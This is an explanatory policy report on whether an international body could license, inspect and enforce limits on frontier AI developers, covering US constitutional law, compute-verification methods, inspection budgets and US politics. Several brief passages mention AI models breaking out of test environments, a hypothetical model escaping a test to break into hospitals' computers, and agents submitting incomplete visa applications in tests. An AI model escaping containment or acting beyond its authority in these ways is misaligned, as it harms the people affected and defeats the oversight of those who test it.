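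If the Senate approved a treaty requiring Tamarack to get a licence from a UN agency, Tamarack could probably ignore the agency until Congress passed implementing legislation. Negotiators could try to make the treaty self-executing, but senators often approve a treaty on condition that it is not, and would very likely do so here. On the usual view, even a self-executing treaty cannot create a federal crime or spend public money by itself.

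This partly answers Kratsios, because the American people's representatives would still have to legislate. The House of Representatives, which has no vote on treaties, would vote on this legislation.

### Can a treaty give Washington new powers?

The federal government has only the powers that the Constitution gives it, and some conservatives fear that a treaty could expand those powers at the states' expense. Their fear goes back to *Missouri v. Holland* (1920). Congress had passed a law to protect migratory birds, and two lower courts had struck it down because they thought the Constitution left the regulation of birds to the states. The United States then made a treaty with Britain, which acted for Canada, to protect the birds, and Congress passed a second law to carry it out. Missouri sued, but the Supreme Court upheld the second law.

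The Court had a chance to reconsider in *Bond v. United States* (2014). Carol Anne Bond had spread toxic chemicals where a woman who was having a baby with Bond's husband would touch them, and the woman burned her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. All nine justices agreed that her conviction could not stand. Six avoided the constitutional question by finding that Congress had not clearly meant the law to cover a local assault. The other three wanted constitutional limits on treaties or on the laws that implement them.

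This dispute matters less for frontier developers than it did in the cases about migratory birds and a burned thumb. Congress can already regulate interstate and foreign commerce, and a company that trains a model on thousands of imported chips and sells it around the world is clearly engaged in both. Congress could therefore license Tamarack without a treaty. The *Bond* ruling might help someone with far fewer chips. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would let people keep the equivalent of at most 16 H100 chips without registering them. A student with 17 could argue that Congress never meant to cover her, so Congress would need to state clearly that it did.

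### Which rights would a company keep?

A treaty cannot take away constitutional rights. Clarice Covert killed her husband, an American sergeant, at an airbase in England in 1953. An agreement with Britain let the American military try soldiers' families there, and a court-martial convicted her without a jury. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), the Supreme Court held that she had been entitled to a civilian trial. Justice Hugo Black, writing for four justices, said no agreement with a foreign country could free Congress or the president from the Constitution's limits. Later courts have accepted this principle.

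American companies also have constitutional rights, and three of those rights would affect any AI agreement. The table shows how they apply to the six steps from dialogue to ownership.

| Step | Compensation for property | Free speech | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Dialogue | None | No problem if attendance is voluntary | None |
| 2. Common standards | Rarely due | A problem if the standards cover opinions | None, unless officials check compliance |
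| 3. Incident reporting | Possible if officials publish trade secrets | Factual reports are probably acceptable | A company can ask a court to review a demand for records |
| 4. Inspection | Possible if inspectors leak secrets | A problem if officials choose a company for its views | A warrant or another form of court review |
| 5. Licensing | Rarely due for a refusal; likely for seized chips or weights | A serious problem for limits on publishing research | As for inspection |
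| 6. Ownership | Market value | The government may not seize a company to punish its views | The new owner can enter, but employees keep some privacy |

The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. If the federal government took Anthropic to give it to the UN, it would have to pay the shareholders what the company was worth. The president could not do this alone. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War to prevent a strike, the Supreme Court made him return them because Congress had not authorised the seizure.

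Licensing is much cheaper for the government. Officials routinely refuse permits, and courts seldom order compensation unless a rule destroys nearly all of a property's value or is unusually severe. Tamarack could still sell its existing models, so it would probably get no compensation for a refused licence. It would have a better claim if an authority confiscated its chips or demanded a copy of its weights.

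Trade secrets can also be property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a dispute over pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that the government may owe compensation if it reveals secrets after promising to keep them confidential. An authority that wants to publish incident reports should therefore tell companies beforehand what it will publish.

The First Amendment's protection of speech would cause little trouble for a limit on training, which a court would probably treat as a rule about industrial activity. It could be a bigger obstacle to a limit on publishing models. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Whether model weights deserve the same protection is unsettled. Weights are mostly instructions for a machine, and nobody can read them, but companies that let anyone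 download a model could argue that this is a form of publishing.

Scher and colleagues' ban on publishing certain AI research is the provision most vulnerable to a constitutional challenge. American judges rarely let the government block publication in advance. One did in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case within months, after another publication printed similar information. To enforce the AI research ban, the government would have to persuade judges that a paper on efficient training methods is as dangerous as a bomb design, and even then the paper might leak.

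Duties to report accidents are safer, but their wording matters. In 2024 an appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they dealt with hate speech and misinformation, because the law forced them to take positions on controversial subjects. Requiring a company to report that a model broke out of its test environment does not raise this problem.

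The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, protects business premises as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that the owner of an Idaho plumbing and electrical business had the right to turn away a federal safety inspector who had no warrant. But an inspector can get a warrant without suspecting a crime if he shows a judge that he chose the business under a neutral plan. Congress adopted a similar arrangement for chemical weapons inspections, so it already has a model for inspecting data centres.

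### Could a foreign official have the last word?

The Constitution sets out how people who exercise significant federal power must be appointed. The president nominates the most senior ones and the Senate confirms them, and Congress may let the president, the courts or heads of departments appoint the rest. A Chinese inspector would not have been appointed in any of these ways. The Supreme Court has never squarely decided whether Congress can give an international body binding power over Americans.

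The federal appeals court in Washington considered a similar question in 2006, in a case about methyl bromide, a gas that strawberry and tomato farmers used to kill pests in the soil. The gas damages the ozone layer, and under the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that protects that layer, member countries meet to decide how much each may keep using for essential purposes. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the American government for allowing more methyl bromide than the countries had agreed to. The court refused to enforce their decision. It said that if such decisions automatically became American law, Congress would have handed its lawmaking power to an international body, or other countries could amend a treaty without the Senate. The court avoided this constitutional problem by treating the decision as a political promise between governments.

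The same reasoning would apply to an AI authority that could change its own rules. If the head of the technical body that Scher and colleagues propose lowered the training limit in an emergency, Tamarack could probably keep following the old limit until an American regulator adopted the new one.

Trade law gives supporters of an authority a more encouraging example. Since 1989, panels that include foreign members have reviewed some American import duties in place of American courts. Canadians or Mexicans can be in the majority, and the panel's decision binds the American agency that set the duty. Opponents challenged the system in the 1990s, but an appeals court dismissed the case without ruling on whether the panels were constitutional, and they have remained in place for decades without a clear answer.

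The safest approach would be for an American official to make every decision that binds a company. Certification already works this way. Congress could also tell an American regulator to refuse a licence whenever the international authority objects, but the regulator's signature would be a formality, and a court might find that the authority was really making the decision. The Chinese inspector's power in the draft treaty is harder to defend, because the inspector's refusal would stop Tamarack even if every American official involved wanted it to continue.

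### What does the UN Charter protect?

When the Senate approved the UN Charter in July 1945, by 89 votes to 2, senators could point to Article 2(7), which bars the UN from intervening in a country's domestic affairs. Regulating a company in California seems to be a domestic affair.

But what counts as a domestic matter can change. In 1923 an earlier world court advised that it depends on "the development of international relations", and in particular on what a country has promised to others. If the United States signed a treaty on AI training, it could no longer tell the other members that training was purely its own affair. Governments have also had little success using the clause to prevent discussion. South Africa cited it in 1946 when India complained to the General Assembly about the treatment of Indians in South Africa, but the Assembly discussed the complaint anyway. An American company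 whose model broke into computers abroad would have an even weaker case for calling the break-in a domestic matter.

Because the clause doesn't cover enforcement measures by the Security Council, the United States would have to rely on its veto to block an order against AI training. In practice the president controls that veto, so it protects companies from other countries only if the president opposes the order. A future president could vote for an order to restrict frontier developers without asking the Senate. Under the United Nations Participation Act of 1945, the president "may" carry out economic measures that the Council has ordered, according to OpenJurist's *22 U.S.C. § 287C*. That power concerns dealings with foreign countries and their citizens, so it would support a ban on exporting AI models much better than a ban on training them in the United States. A president who tried to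 use it to ban domestic training would face a lawsuit, and probably an angry Congress.

### When Congress overrode a UN embargo

Congress has overridden a binding Security Council order before. A white minority government in Southern Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, declared independence from Britain in 1965 to avoid sharing power with the black majority. The Council imposed an embargo on several Rhodesian exports in December 1966 and widened it in 1968. The United States voted for both resolutions, and President Johnson used the Participation Act to enforce them.

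One of the banned exports was chrome, which steelmakers need. American companies had to buy more of it from the Soviet Union, and some members of Congress thought this absurd during the Cold War. In 1971 Congress passed the Byrd Amendment, which prevented the president from banning imports of a strategic material from a non-communist country while the United States allowed imports of the same material from communist ones. The amendment never mentioned Rhodesia, but everyone understood that it was meant to allow imports of Rhodesian chrome. In February 1972 the Security Council declared that any such law would break a member's obligations.

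Charles Diggs, a black congressman from Michigan, sued to stop the imports. The Center for Constitutional Rights brought the case for the Congressional Black Caucus, Zimbabwean exiles and others, according to its *Diggs v. Schultz Historic Case*. The plaintiffs lost in the D.C. Circuit in *Diggs v. Shultz* (1972). The judges recognised that Congress had openly disregarded a treaty, but held that it was entitled to. Under American law a treaty and an act of Congress have equal rank, so if they conflict, the later one applies.

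The GAO, Congress's audit office, later explained that American laws took precedence over the UN resolution, so companies that imported Rhodesian chrome violated international sanctions without breaking American law. This continued until March 1977, when the U.S. Congress (1977) passed an act to halt the imports.

The chrome case should reassure anyone who fears that a UN body could force American companies to obey it against the will of Congress. Even if a president supported an order to stop Tamarack's training run, and the Council adopted it, Congress could pass a law allowing the run and override a presidential veto with a two-thirds vote in each house. Tamarack could then continue, though the United States would have broken its commitment to other countries, which would have its own consequences.

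### Is signing a treaty a loss of sovereignty?

Defenders of international agreements often reply that a country uses its sovereignty when it signs a treaty. The same world court took this view in another 1923 case, after Germany turned a British steamship, the *Wimbledon*, away from the Kiel Canal. The peace treaty after the First World War required Germany to keep the canal open, but Germany argued that this duty could not override its rights as a neutral state. The court answered that the right to make international commitments is part of sovereignty.

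Trump behaves as if he agrees, at least in other areas. Qazinform's *Trump threatens Iran, pushes ‘Super Intelligence’ and challenges UN in sweeping address* (2026) reports that on the day of his speech he signed an agreement with Denmark and Greenland that expands the American military presence on the island. Denmark remained a sovereign country when it agreed to accept more foreign troops. In the speech, Trump thanked the Security Council for approving his peace plan for Gaza and the international board that it created.

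So a blanket claim that AI agreements violate American sovereignty is wrong. But formal consent may not mean much, as when Germany signed the peace treaty because it had lost a war. Consent also has more value when people know what they are agreeing to and can change their minds. A country gives up very little by accepting a fixed duty to report accidents, but if it joins an authority with power to write new rules, it agrees to things nobody has thought of yet, on behalf of people who may still be too young to vote.

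A good exit clause would help protect American sovereignty. The United States might lose some trade by leaving a certification system, but it would lose its large chip clusters by leaving Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. A senator could consistently support certification and call the draft treaty a surrender of sovereignty.

The UN does not claim the power that Trump rejects. NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* reports that when Kratsios made similar remarks in 2025, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, replied that regulation stays "in sovereign jurisdictions" and that the UN only provides places to cooperate. This is true of the panel and the Dialogue. Kratsios could answer that he worries about where they will lead, but they cannot lead to binding rules for American companies unless the American government takes part.

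### What about everyone else's sovereignty?

If people should be able to remove those who make decisions for them, that applies to Kenyans as much as to Americans. Kratsios said in New Delhi that a billion people use the leading American AI platforms, and more than three-quarters of them live outside the United States. Those users abroad have no vote on how American officials or companies run the platforms.

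In his speech, for example, he reminded the Indians that Trump had repealed the previous administration's rule on AI exports, which had put countries such as India in a "second tier". Indians were presumably glad of the repeal, but both decisions were made in Washington, by different officials, and Indian voters could not remove any of them. The same was true of the export controls on Anthropic's most capable model.

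Leaders of countries without frontier developers have complained about this for some time. In 2025, Sierra Leone's foreign minister, Musa Timothy Kabba, told the Security Council that a few countries and companies were "wielding such immense power over the rest of the world", according to the United Nations. Guterres said in New Delhi that AI's future must not be left to "the whims of a few billionaires", as The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance* reports.

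Kratsios answers that other countries should buy American AI and run it themselves, on infrastructure within their borders and under their own laws. "They build it; it's yours," he said of the American companies. This is a serious answer, because a government that has a model on its own computers can keep using it whatever Washington decides, as the Pentagon could keep using the version of Claude it had already installed. The government can also forbid uses it dislikes.

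But the answer covers only the models a country chooses to install. The US government can still block access to the next model or to the chips needed to run it. Banning a dangerous American model also does not protect a country if the model escapes from a test in California and breaks into its hospitals' computers. Americans face the same risk from foreign models. Nonzero's *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism* complains that Kratsios never explained how sovereignty would protect Americans from a pandemic that someone abroad started with AI's help.

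None of this shows that the UN should license American companies. If a decision in San Francisco can harm people in Freetown, they have a good claim to a warning, an explanation and perhaps compensation. Letting their government forbid the decision would go much further, especially if it could then outvote the people who live and work in San Francisco. Incident reports and shared test results would meet much of the claim, and Congress could require both without giving any foreign official power over an American company.

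## Could an international authority detect and stop violations?

An international authority could probably detect a very large training run, because it would need hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and as much electricity as a city. Small runs would be far harder to find, and the authority could do almost nothing about a stolen copy of a model. Punishing a violation would be harder still, because the authority would depend on governments to act against a company, and no UN body can force the United States or China to accept a penalty.

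### What would inspectors have to check?

Whether an international authority could detect and stop violations depends on the rule. If a treaty limits training, inspectors need to know who has the chips, which buildings they are in and what they are computing. If a treaty covers how developers test, protect or release their models, inspectors also need access to the models. To enforce a ban on certain research, inspectors would have to find out what people are working on.

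Chips are easier to check than model weights or training methods because they are physical objects and only a few factories can make the best ones. Model weights are files, and a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would fit on a portable drive. A written description of a cheaper training method would take up even less space.

### How many chips does a training run need?

An H100 chip can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend part of a training run waiting for data, so suppose each one averages 40% of its peak speed. Thirty days is about 2.6 million seconds, so 1,000 H100s would perform:

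1,000 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 2.6 × 10⁶ ≈ 10²⁴ FLOP

A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is closer to what frontier developers do, is 500 times larger and would take about 500,000 H100s for the same 30 days. At the 2025 price Scher and colleagues give, those chips would cost more than $15 billion.

The table combines this arithmetic with power and cooling estimates from *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce AI treaties.

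| H100s | Power | Training in 30 days | What an observer would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 10²³ FLOP | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 10²⁴ FLOP | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or supermarket |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 10²⁵ FLOP | Large cooling towers beside a fairly small building |
| 500,000 | 500 MW | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | One enormous site or several very large ones |

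These figures are only a guide. Chips can work faster if they store numbers less precisely. Scher and colleagues assume about two and a half times the speed used here, which is why the imaginary company Tamarack needed only twelve days for its run. A violator could also use fewer chips for longer, since 10,000 H100s could do more than 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare address this by also limiting how fast a cluster may compute. The lower of the two limits equals the combined peak speed of 10,000 H100s.

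### Which methods exist now?

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) divides verification methods into those that need no help from the country under suspicion, those that need its permission, and those that need special rules for chips. The methods that need the least permission are mostly available already, but they reveal the least about what a chip is doing.

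| Method | What it could show | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Large data centres | Exists |
| Electricity records | Large, steady power use | Exists, if the utility cooperates |
| Chip register | Who has the chips | Private estimates exist; a world register is only proposed |
| Location signals from chips | Roughly where a chip is | Technically possible, according to Nvidia staff; not yet compulsory |
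| On-site inspection | Whether the declared chips are there | Exists for nuclear and chemical sites; proposed for AI |
| Records kept by chips | What a chip has computed | Some security features exist; the full system is proposed |
| Network taps and power sensors | Whether a developer's records are complete | Proposed, with early designs |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Hidden sites, false records, banned research | Exists in other fields; could start quickly |

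### Finding data centres and chips

Satellites can find a large AI data centre because its chips give off so much heat. A building with 10,000 H100s stands out because it needs cooling towers usually seen on far larger buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a computer program searched satellite images for data centres. It found every one above 10 MW but missed all four below that. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies may do better.

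Scher and colleagues' draft treaty limits training runs to 10²⁴ FLOP, which is about ten times too low for satellites to enforce. A month-long run of that size needs only about 1 MW. Electricity records wouldn't help much either, since millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as 100 H100 chips.

A government could also hide a bigger site by building it underground or inside a factory that already uses a lot of power. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could completely rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though concealing the larger number would be difficult. With 100,000, a cheat could reach 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about five months.

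*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) therefore recommends tracking chips rather than trying to find rogue data centres. Of about 20.2 million advanced AI chips, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but it has identified the buildings for only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect around a million chips to remain unaccounted for after further work. That is twice as many as the largest run in the table needs, although a violator would have to gather them undetected.

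New chips are easier to track, since an authority could record each one at the factory and check that it arrives at a declared data centre. The authority could later check roughly where a chip is by timing its reply to a signal from a server in a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within ten milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server.

The American Chip Security Act, which was still a bill in early December, could require such checks on exported chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Nvidia representatives told Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster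 said they never put this in writing.

The bill would be a partial model for a world register at best. It covers chips in foreign countries, so it would not track those in a Texas data centre. The government could also choose audits instead of location signals. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the version from March requires audits to be "periodic" but not unannounced, which could give a smuggler time to move chips before the auditors arrive. (Rehman says she has no legal experience, but the objection is a sensible one.)

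### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can borrow many of the IAEA's methods. They could count chips, seal equipment and install cameras that show whether anyone has tampered with them. They could also visit during construction to check that the plans include every room.

None of this shows whether a chip is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper without formal peer review, suggests checking a developer's own records in two stages. The developer saves its code, data and copies of the model at intervals during training. Inspectors first repeat small parts of the run on computers that both sides trust, to see whether they get the same result. They then use measurements such as power use to check that the recorded work accounts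 for everything the chips could have done. If Tamarack's records account for only 70% of the work its chips performed, Tamarack has to explain the rest.

The developer would worry about showing anyone its code. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes devices that monitor every cable into and out of a data centre. The devices would record a "hash" of the data, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data, rather than give inspectors the data itself. An auditor could later ask for a particular piece of data, check it against the hash and examine it in a secure facility. The related design in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* could in principle use off-the-shelf parts with existing chips, but its designers want people to look for flaws on paper before anyone tests it in a laboratory.

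Chips could also keep the records themselves. Many already have security features that prevent tampering with their software, and the same features might produce a reliable log. But China and the United States would each have to trust logs from the other's chips, and a government could order the chip's designer, the factory and the data centre to help it cheat.

Whistleblowers are useful because a large violation involves many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. Anyone on a secret project of that size might report it, as might the people who built the data centre. Whistleblowers may also be the best way to discover banned research, which needn't leave any trace in a chip's records. However, a government could choose a small, loyal team and watch its members closely. AI could help keep the team small by doing work that used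 to require more people.

Baker and colleagues think these methods could eventually give governments several separate ways to detect a violation. If three independent methods each had a 50% chance of success, a violator would have a one in eight chance of escaping all of them. The chance of escape would be higher if one corrupt official could disable two methods at once. Baker and colleagues also expect violators to be able to get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

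Harack and colleagues are more optimistic about timing in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). They think governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. But Baker and colleagues found that only a few million dollars a year went into the relevant hardware research in 2024 and 2025, so that effort had hardly begun.

### Why limits on compute wear out

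Training a model of a given capability takes less computation each year. At the threefold annual improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, a model that takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take only 10²⁴ FLOP less than six years from now. Someone could then train it in a month with 1,000 H100 chips, in a building that satellites would probably miss.

An authority could lower its limit to keep up, but it would then have to watch many more places. A 2023 estimate counted between 335 and 1,325 data centres of all kinds above 10 MW, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW, which is enough power for 100 H100s. Better chips would make monitoring harder by fitting more computing power into each building. Developers are also learning to divide a training run among several smaller sites, none of which looks suspicious on its own.

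A limit on training also does nothing about a model that already exists. Thieves who copy its weights avoid the expense of training. They still need chips to run the model, but far fewer than its developer needed to train it, and they may be able to rent those chips from a company that doesn't know what the thieves are running.

Violators could download open models instead of stealing closed ones. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B are both free to download, and each was trained with several times as much computation as the draft treaty would allow for a new model. The draft sets a stricter limit on the computation used to improve such models, but this would be hard to enforce because 100 H100 chips in a container could reach it in about a month.

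A compute limit is still useful if the main danger comes from models that only the largest data centres can train. It might delay when many people can build such models. But it would be a poor way to control how people use models they already have, so an authority would also need rules on security and incident reports.

### Who controls the supply of chips?

The supply chain is the best place to enforce a compute limit because few companies can make advanced AI chips. The chain depends on TSMC in Taiwan, ASML in the Netherlands, and three makers of high-bandwidth memory: Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. TSMC also does most of the specialised packaging. Koopmanschap and Barten think that governments could halt all production of these chips as a last resort, and that nobody today could secretly build a factory to make them.

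But governments hold the power to control chips. Washington controls exports by Nvidia and other American chip designers, and it can often restrict foreign products that contain American technology. The Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean governments have power over the companies on their territory. An international authority would control chips only to the extent that these governments agreed to act on its behalf.

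Congress seems likely to tighten American export controls. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on 3 December 2026 a Senate committee chairman gave the last approval needed to add the Chip Security Act and two other bills to the annual defence bill. The bills would restrict sales of Nvidia's chips and ASML's machines to China. They were not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. A year earlier, according to Eastland, Nvidia had successfully lobbied to remove a similar measure, with White House support. An international authority that relied on American export controls would be subject to such changes in American policy.

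Withholding new chips would also work slowly, because a country that already had 500,000 could still use them to finish a forbidden training run. It would fall behind only as others bought better chips, and the threat of being cut off would give it a strong reason to develop its own. Control of the supply chain would therefore be more useful for keeping new countries out of the race than for stopping one that already has large data centres.

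### What could the authority do to a violator?

Suppose inspectors discover that an American company has trained a model ten times larger than a treaty allows. The authority could publish its findings and, if it issued licences, withdraw the company's. To go further, it would have to ask the American government, which could fine the company, seize its chips or prosecute its executives. If the government cooperated, the company would probably obey within days, but the authority couldn't be sure that nobody had kept a copy of the model.

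Some researchers want chips to stop working unless they regularly receive a new digital licence. An authority that issued the licences could halt a training run remotely. This is still a proposal, and it would give enormous power to whoever held the keys for issuing licences. A mistake could shut down a hospital's computers, and a hacker who stole the keys could cause far more damage. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any such action. The American government would probably insist on being one of them, which would give it a veto.

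The authority would find it much harder to detect and stop violations if the government protected the company. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told its board in June 2026 that the agency had stopped all field inspections in Iran in February (IAEA (2026)). By September, it had carried out only one more, at a power station. Dünya's *UAEA'dan İran uyarısı* (2026) reports that Grossi called this a serious concern and asked for a return to diplomacy. The agency had also lost track of Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium. Its board had reported Iran to the Security Council for breaking its obligations, but that did not restore the inspectors' access.

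AI inspectors could lose track of a developer even faster. If a government locked them out for six months, a developer with 100,000 H100s could perform about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time. A treaty could treat the refusal to admit inspectors as a violation, so that other governments could cut off trade, chips or cloud computing without waiting for proof of what was happening inside. These penalties might work against a country that depends on imported chips. The IAEA's recent experience in Syria is more encouraging, but the agency settled its old questions there only after the government fell and its successor cooperated.

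A permanent member of the Security Council could veto any penalty that needed the Council's approval. In 1986, the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting rebels in Nicaragua and mining its harbours. The United States rejected the ruling and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. The General Assembly then voted 94 to 3 to urge it to comply, but it still did not.

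Other governments can punish a permanent member without the Council. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and vetoed a resolution against the invasion, the United States, the European Union and others imposed sanctions and restricted chip exports. This made the war more expensive for Russia but did not end it. Punishing the United States over AI would be harder, because many of the countries that might try depend on American technology and military protection.

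For the United States and China, the most credible penalty would be the end of the agreement. If either country caught the other's companies breaking a limit, it could resume its own training, which would give a government that valued the other's restraint a reason to comply. The threat depends on catching a violation before the violator gains a lead that the other side cannot close. A country such as Kenya could not make this threat, because it has no large training runs to resume.

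### Could it pay for enough inspectors?

The IAEA, the obvious comparison, has a regular budget of €442.1 million for 2026, including €171.4 million for nuclear verification, according to its *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025). The verification budget would buy about 6,000 H100 chips at the 2025 price. The agency has about 2,500 staff, not all of them inspectors, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Inside the IAEA, where the world's nuclear order is secured*.

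With that money, the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 2025 and maintained almost 1,400 cameras, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The agency covers more than 1,300 facilities. The body that enforces the chemical weapons treaty has only about 100 inspectors, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026).

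An AI authority that visited only data centres above 10 MW might have about as many sites to inspect as the IAEA. The cost would rise sharply if inspectors had to stay on site, because keeping one person there day and night takes about five employees. Covering 1,000 sites would take 5,000 people, twice the IAEA's entire staff. Cameras and sensors could replace most of them, but only if governments trusted the equipment.

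The IAEA can barely pay for its existing work. Its members froze the 2026 budget at its 2025 level, without adjusting for inflation. In June, the agency had enough money to operate only until mid-August, and more than half its members had not paid their contributions for the year, according to the European Union's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026).

The UN lacks the money to help. Its regular budget for 2026 is $3.45 billion, about $270 million less than in 2025 (IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*). The Secretariat has cut 3,116 posts, and Guterres has proposed a slightly smaller budget for 2027 (allAfrica's *'Need for UN Has Never Been Greater,' UN Chief Says* (2026)). In October, members still owed $1.46 billion to the regular budget, and one country owed more than 90% of it (Business Standard's *India flags high unpaid UN dues,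 raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch* (2026)).

The United States paid the UN $725 million in September but still owed $1.31 billion, according to NDTV's *UN's Next Chief Faces Wars, Divisions, And An Empty Bank Account* (2026), which adds that American officials have spoken of putting the UN on a "starvation diet". An authority financed in the same way would depend on the government whose companies it most needed to inspect, and that government could weaken it just by paying late.

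A fee on chips would provide a steadier income. At 2025 prices, a 1% charge on 500,000 H100s would raise about $156 million, nearly as much as the IAEA spends on verification. The companies could easily afford it. But national governments would have to collect the fee and pass it on, so they could still withhold the money in a dispute.

Recruiting qualified people might be even harder than finding the money. Counting chips takes careful training but little knowledge of AI. To examine a frontier model, the authority would need people who can find hidden behaviour, detect false training records and break into secure computers. Frontier developers want the same people and can offer them several times a UN salary, plus shares. Salaries for 300 such specialists at $500,000 each would cost $150 million a year, and the authority would have to persuade its members to pay them far more than other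 international officials.

The authority could borrow experts from national bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute, or hire independent testers. Borrowed staff would cost less, but a company might suspect them of spying for their own governments. People who had recently left a frontier developer would know where to look for problems, but might own its shares or hope to return.

Even excellent staff would be limited by the science of testing. MIRI, the institute where Scher and colleagues work, reports in its *Summary* (2026) of verification methods that AI abilities are still growing faster than evaluators' ability to test them. An inspector could confirm that Tamarack had run every required test and still not know whether the model was safe.

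## Would governments agree to it, and what are they building instead?

An authority that relies on governments for money, access and penalties can't work unless the most important governments want it. As of December 2026, the United States rejects any international body with power over American AI companies. China says it wants AI governance within the UN, but its leaders talk about access to the technology and have made no known offer to let foreign inspectors into Chinese companies. The two countries are setting up a hotline for AI accidents instead, and Britain hopes the G20 will agree on safety standards in 2027.

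### What would the United States sign?

The American position has hardened quickly. In March 2024, under President Biden, the United States sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which passed without a vote. In August 2025, under President Trump, it allowed the resolution creating the UN's scientific panel and Dialogue to pass without a vote too. But when the Assembly voted on the panel's 40 members in February 2026, 117 countries supported the list and only the United States and Paraguay opposed it. The American delegate said the panel, which can only write reports, went beyond the UN's proper role.

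Trump has also withdrawn from much of the UN system. The United States left the World Health Organization in January 2026, and that month he ordered the country's withdrawal from 66 international bodies, about half of them connected to the UN. He kept the country in the IAEA, the civil aviation agency and the International Telecommunication Union, which sets technical standards for communications. Washington would be more likely to accept an AI body like these, with a narrow technical job and an American seat, than one like the climate convention, which was on the list of 66.

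The United States may also try to stop other countries from going ahead without it. In October 2025, members of the International Maritime Organization, a UN agency, were about to adopt a charge on ships' carbon emissions. The American government threatened the charge's supporters with tariffs and visa restrictions, and members voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year.

Trump repeated his refusal on 19 November 2026 at a summit of Pacific Rim economies in Shenzhen. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" of what he calls superintelligence. In the same speech he said the technology had "some bad elements" that needed careful management.

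So far most of that management is voluntary. On 29 September Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to police themselves through internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). CNA notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. A company that ignored it would risk embarrassment and perhaps anger Trump, who has already used export controls against one developer.

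Compulsory rules may follow. On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The group has 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to make recommendations. Clayton wants a system for reporting accidents, and cited a case in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests. MeriTalk says the group is considering making reports mandatory.

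The Justice Department has set up its own task force to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the task force's founding memorandum also calls for advice on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". The task force is therefore unlikely to propose licensing.

Some members of Congress want to go further. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require developers of the largest models to put them through an Energy Department testing programme before release. Companies that refused would face fines of at least $1 million a day. This would be close to licensing, step 5 on the six-step scale, but American officials would run it.

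The November 2026 elections may help such bills, since Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) refers to newly elected Democratic majorities. Trump could still veto the bills. A treaty would be even harder to pass, because it needs the support of the president and two-thirds of the Senate.

### A hotline between two rivals

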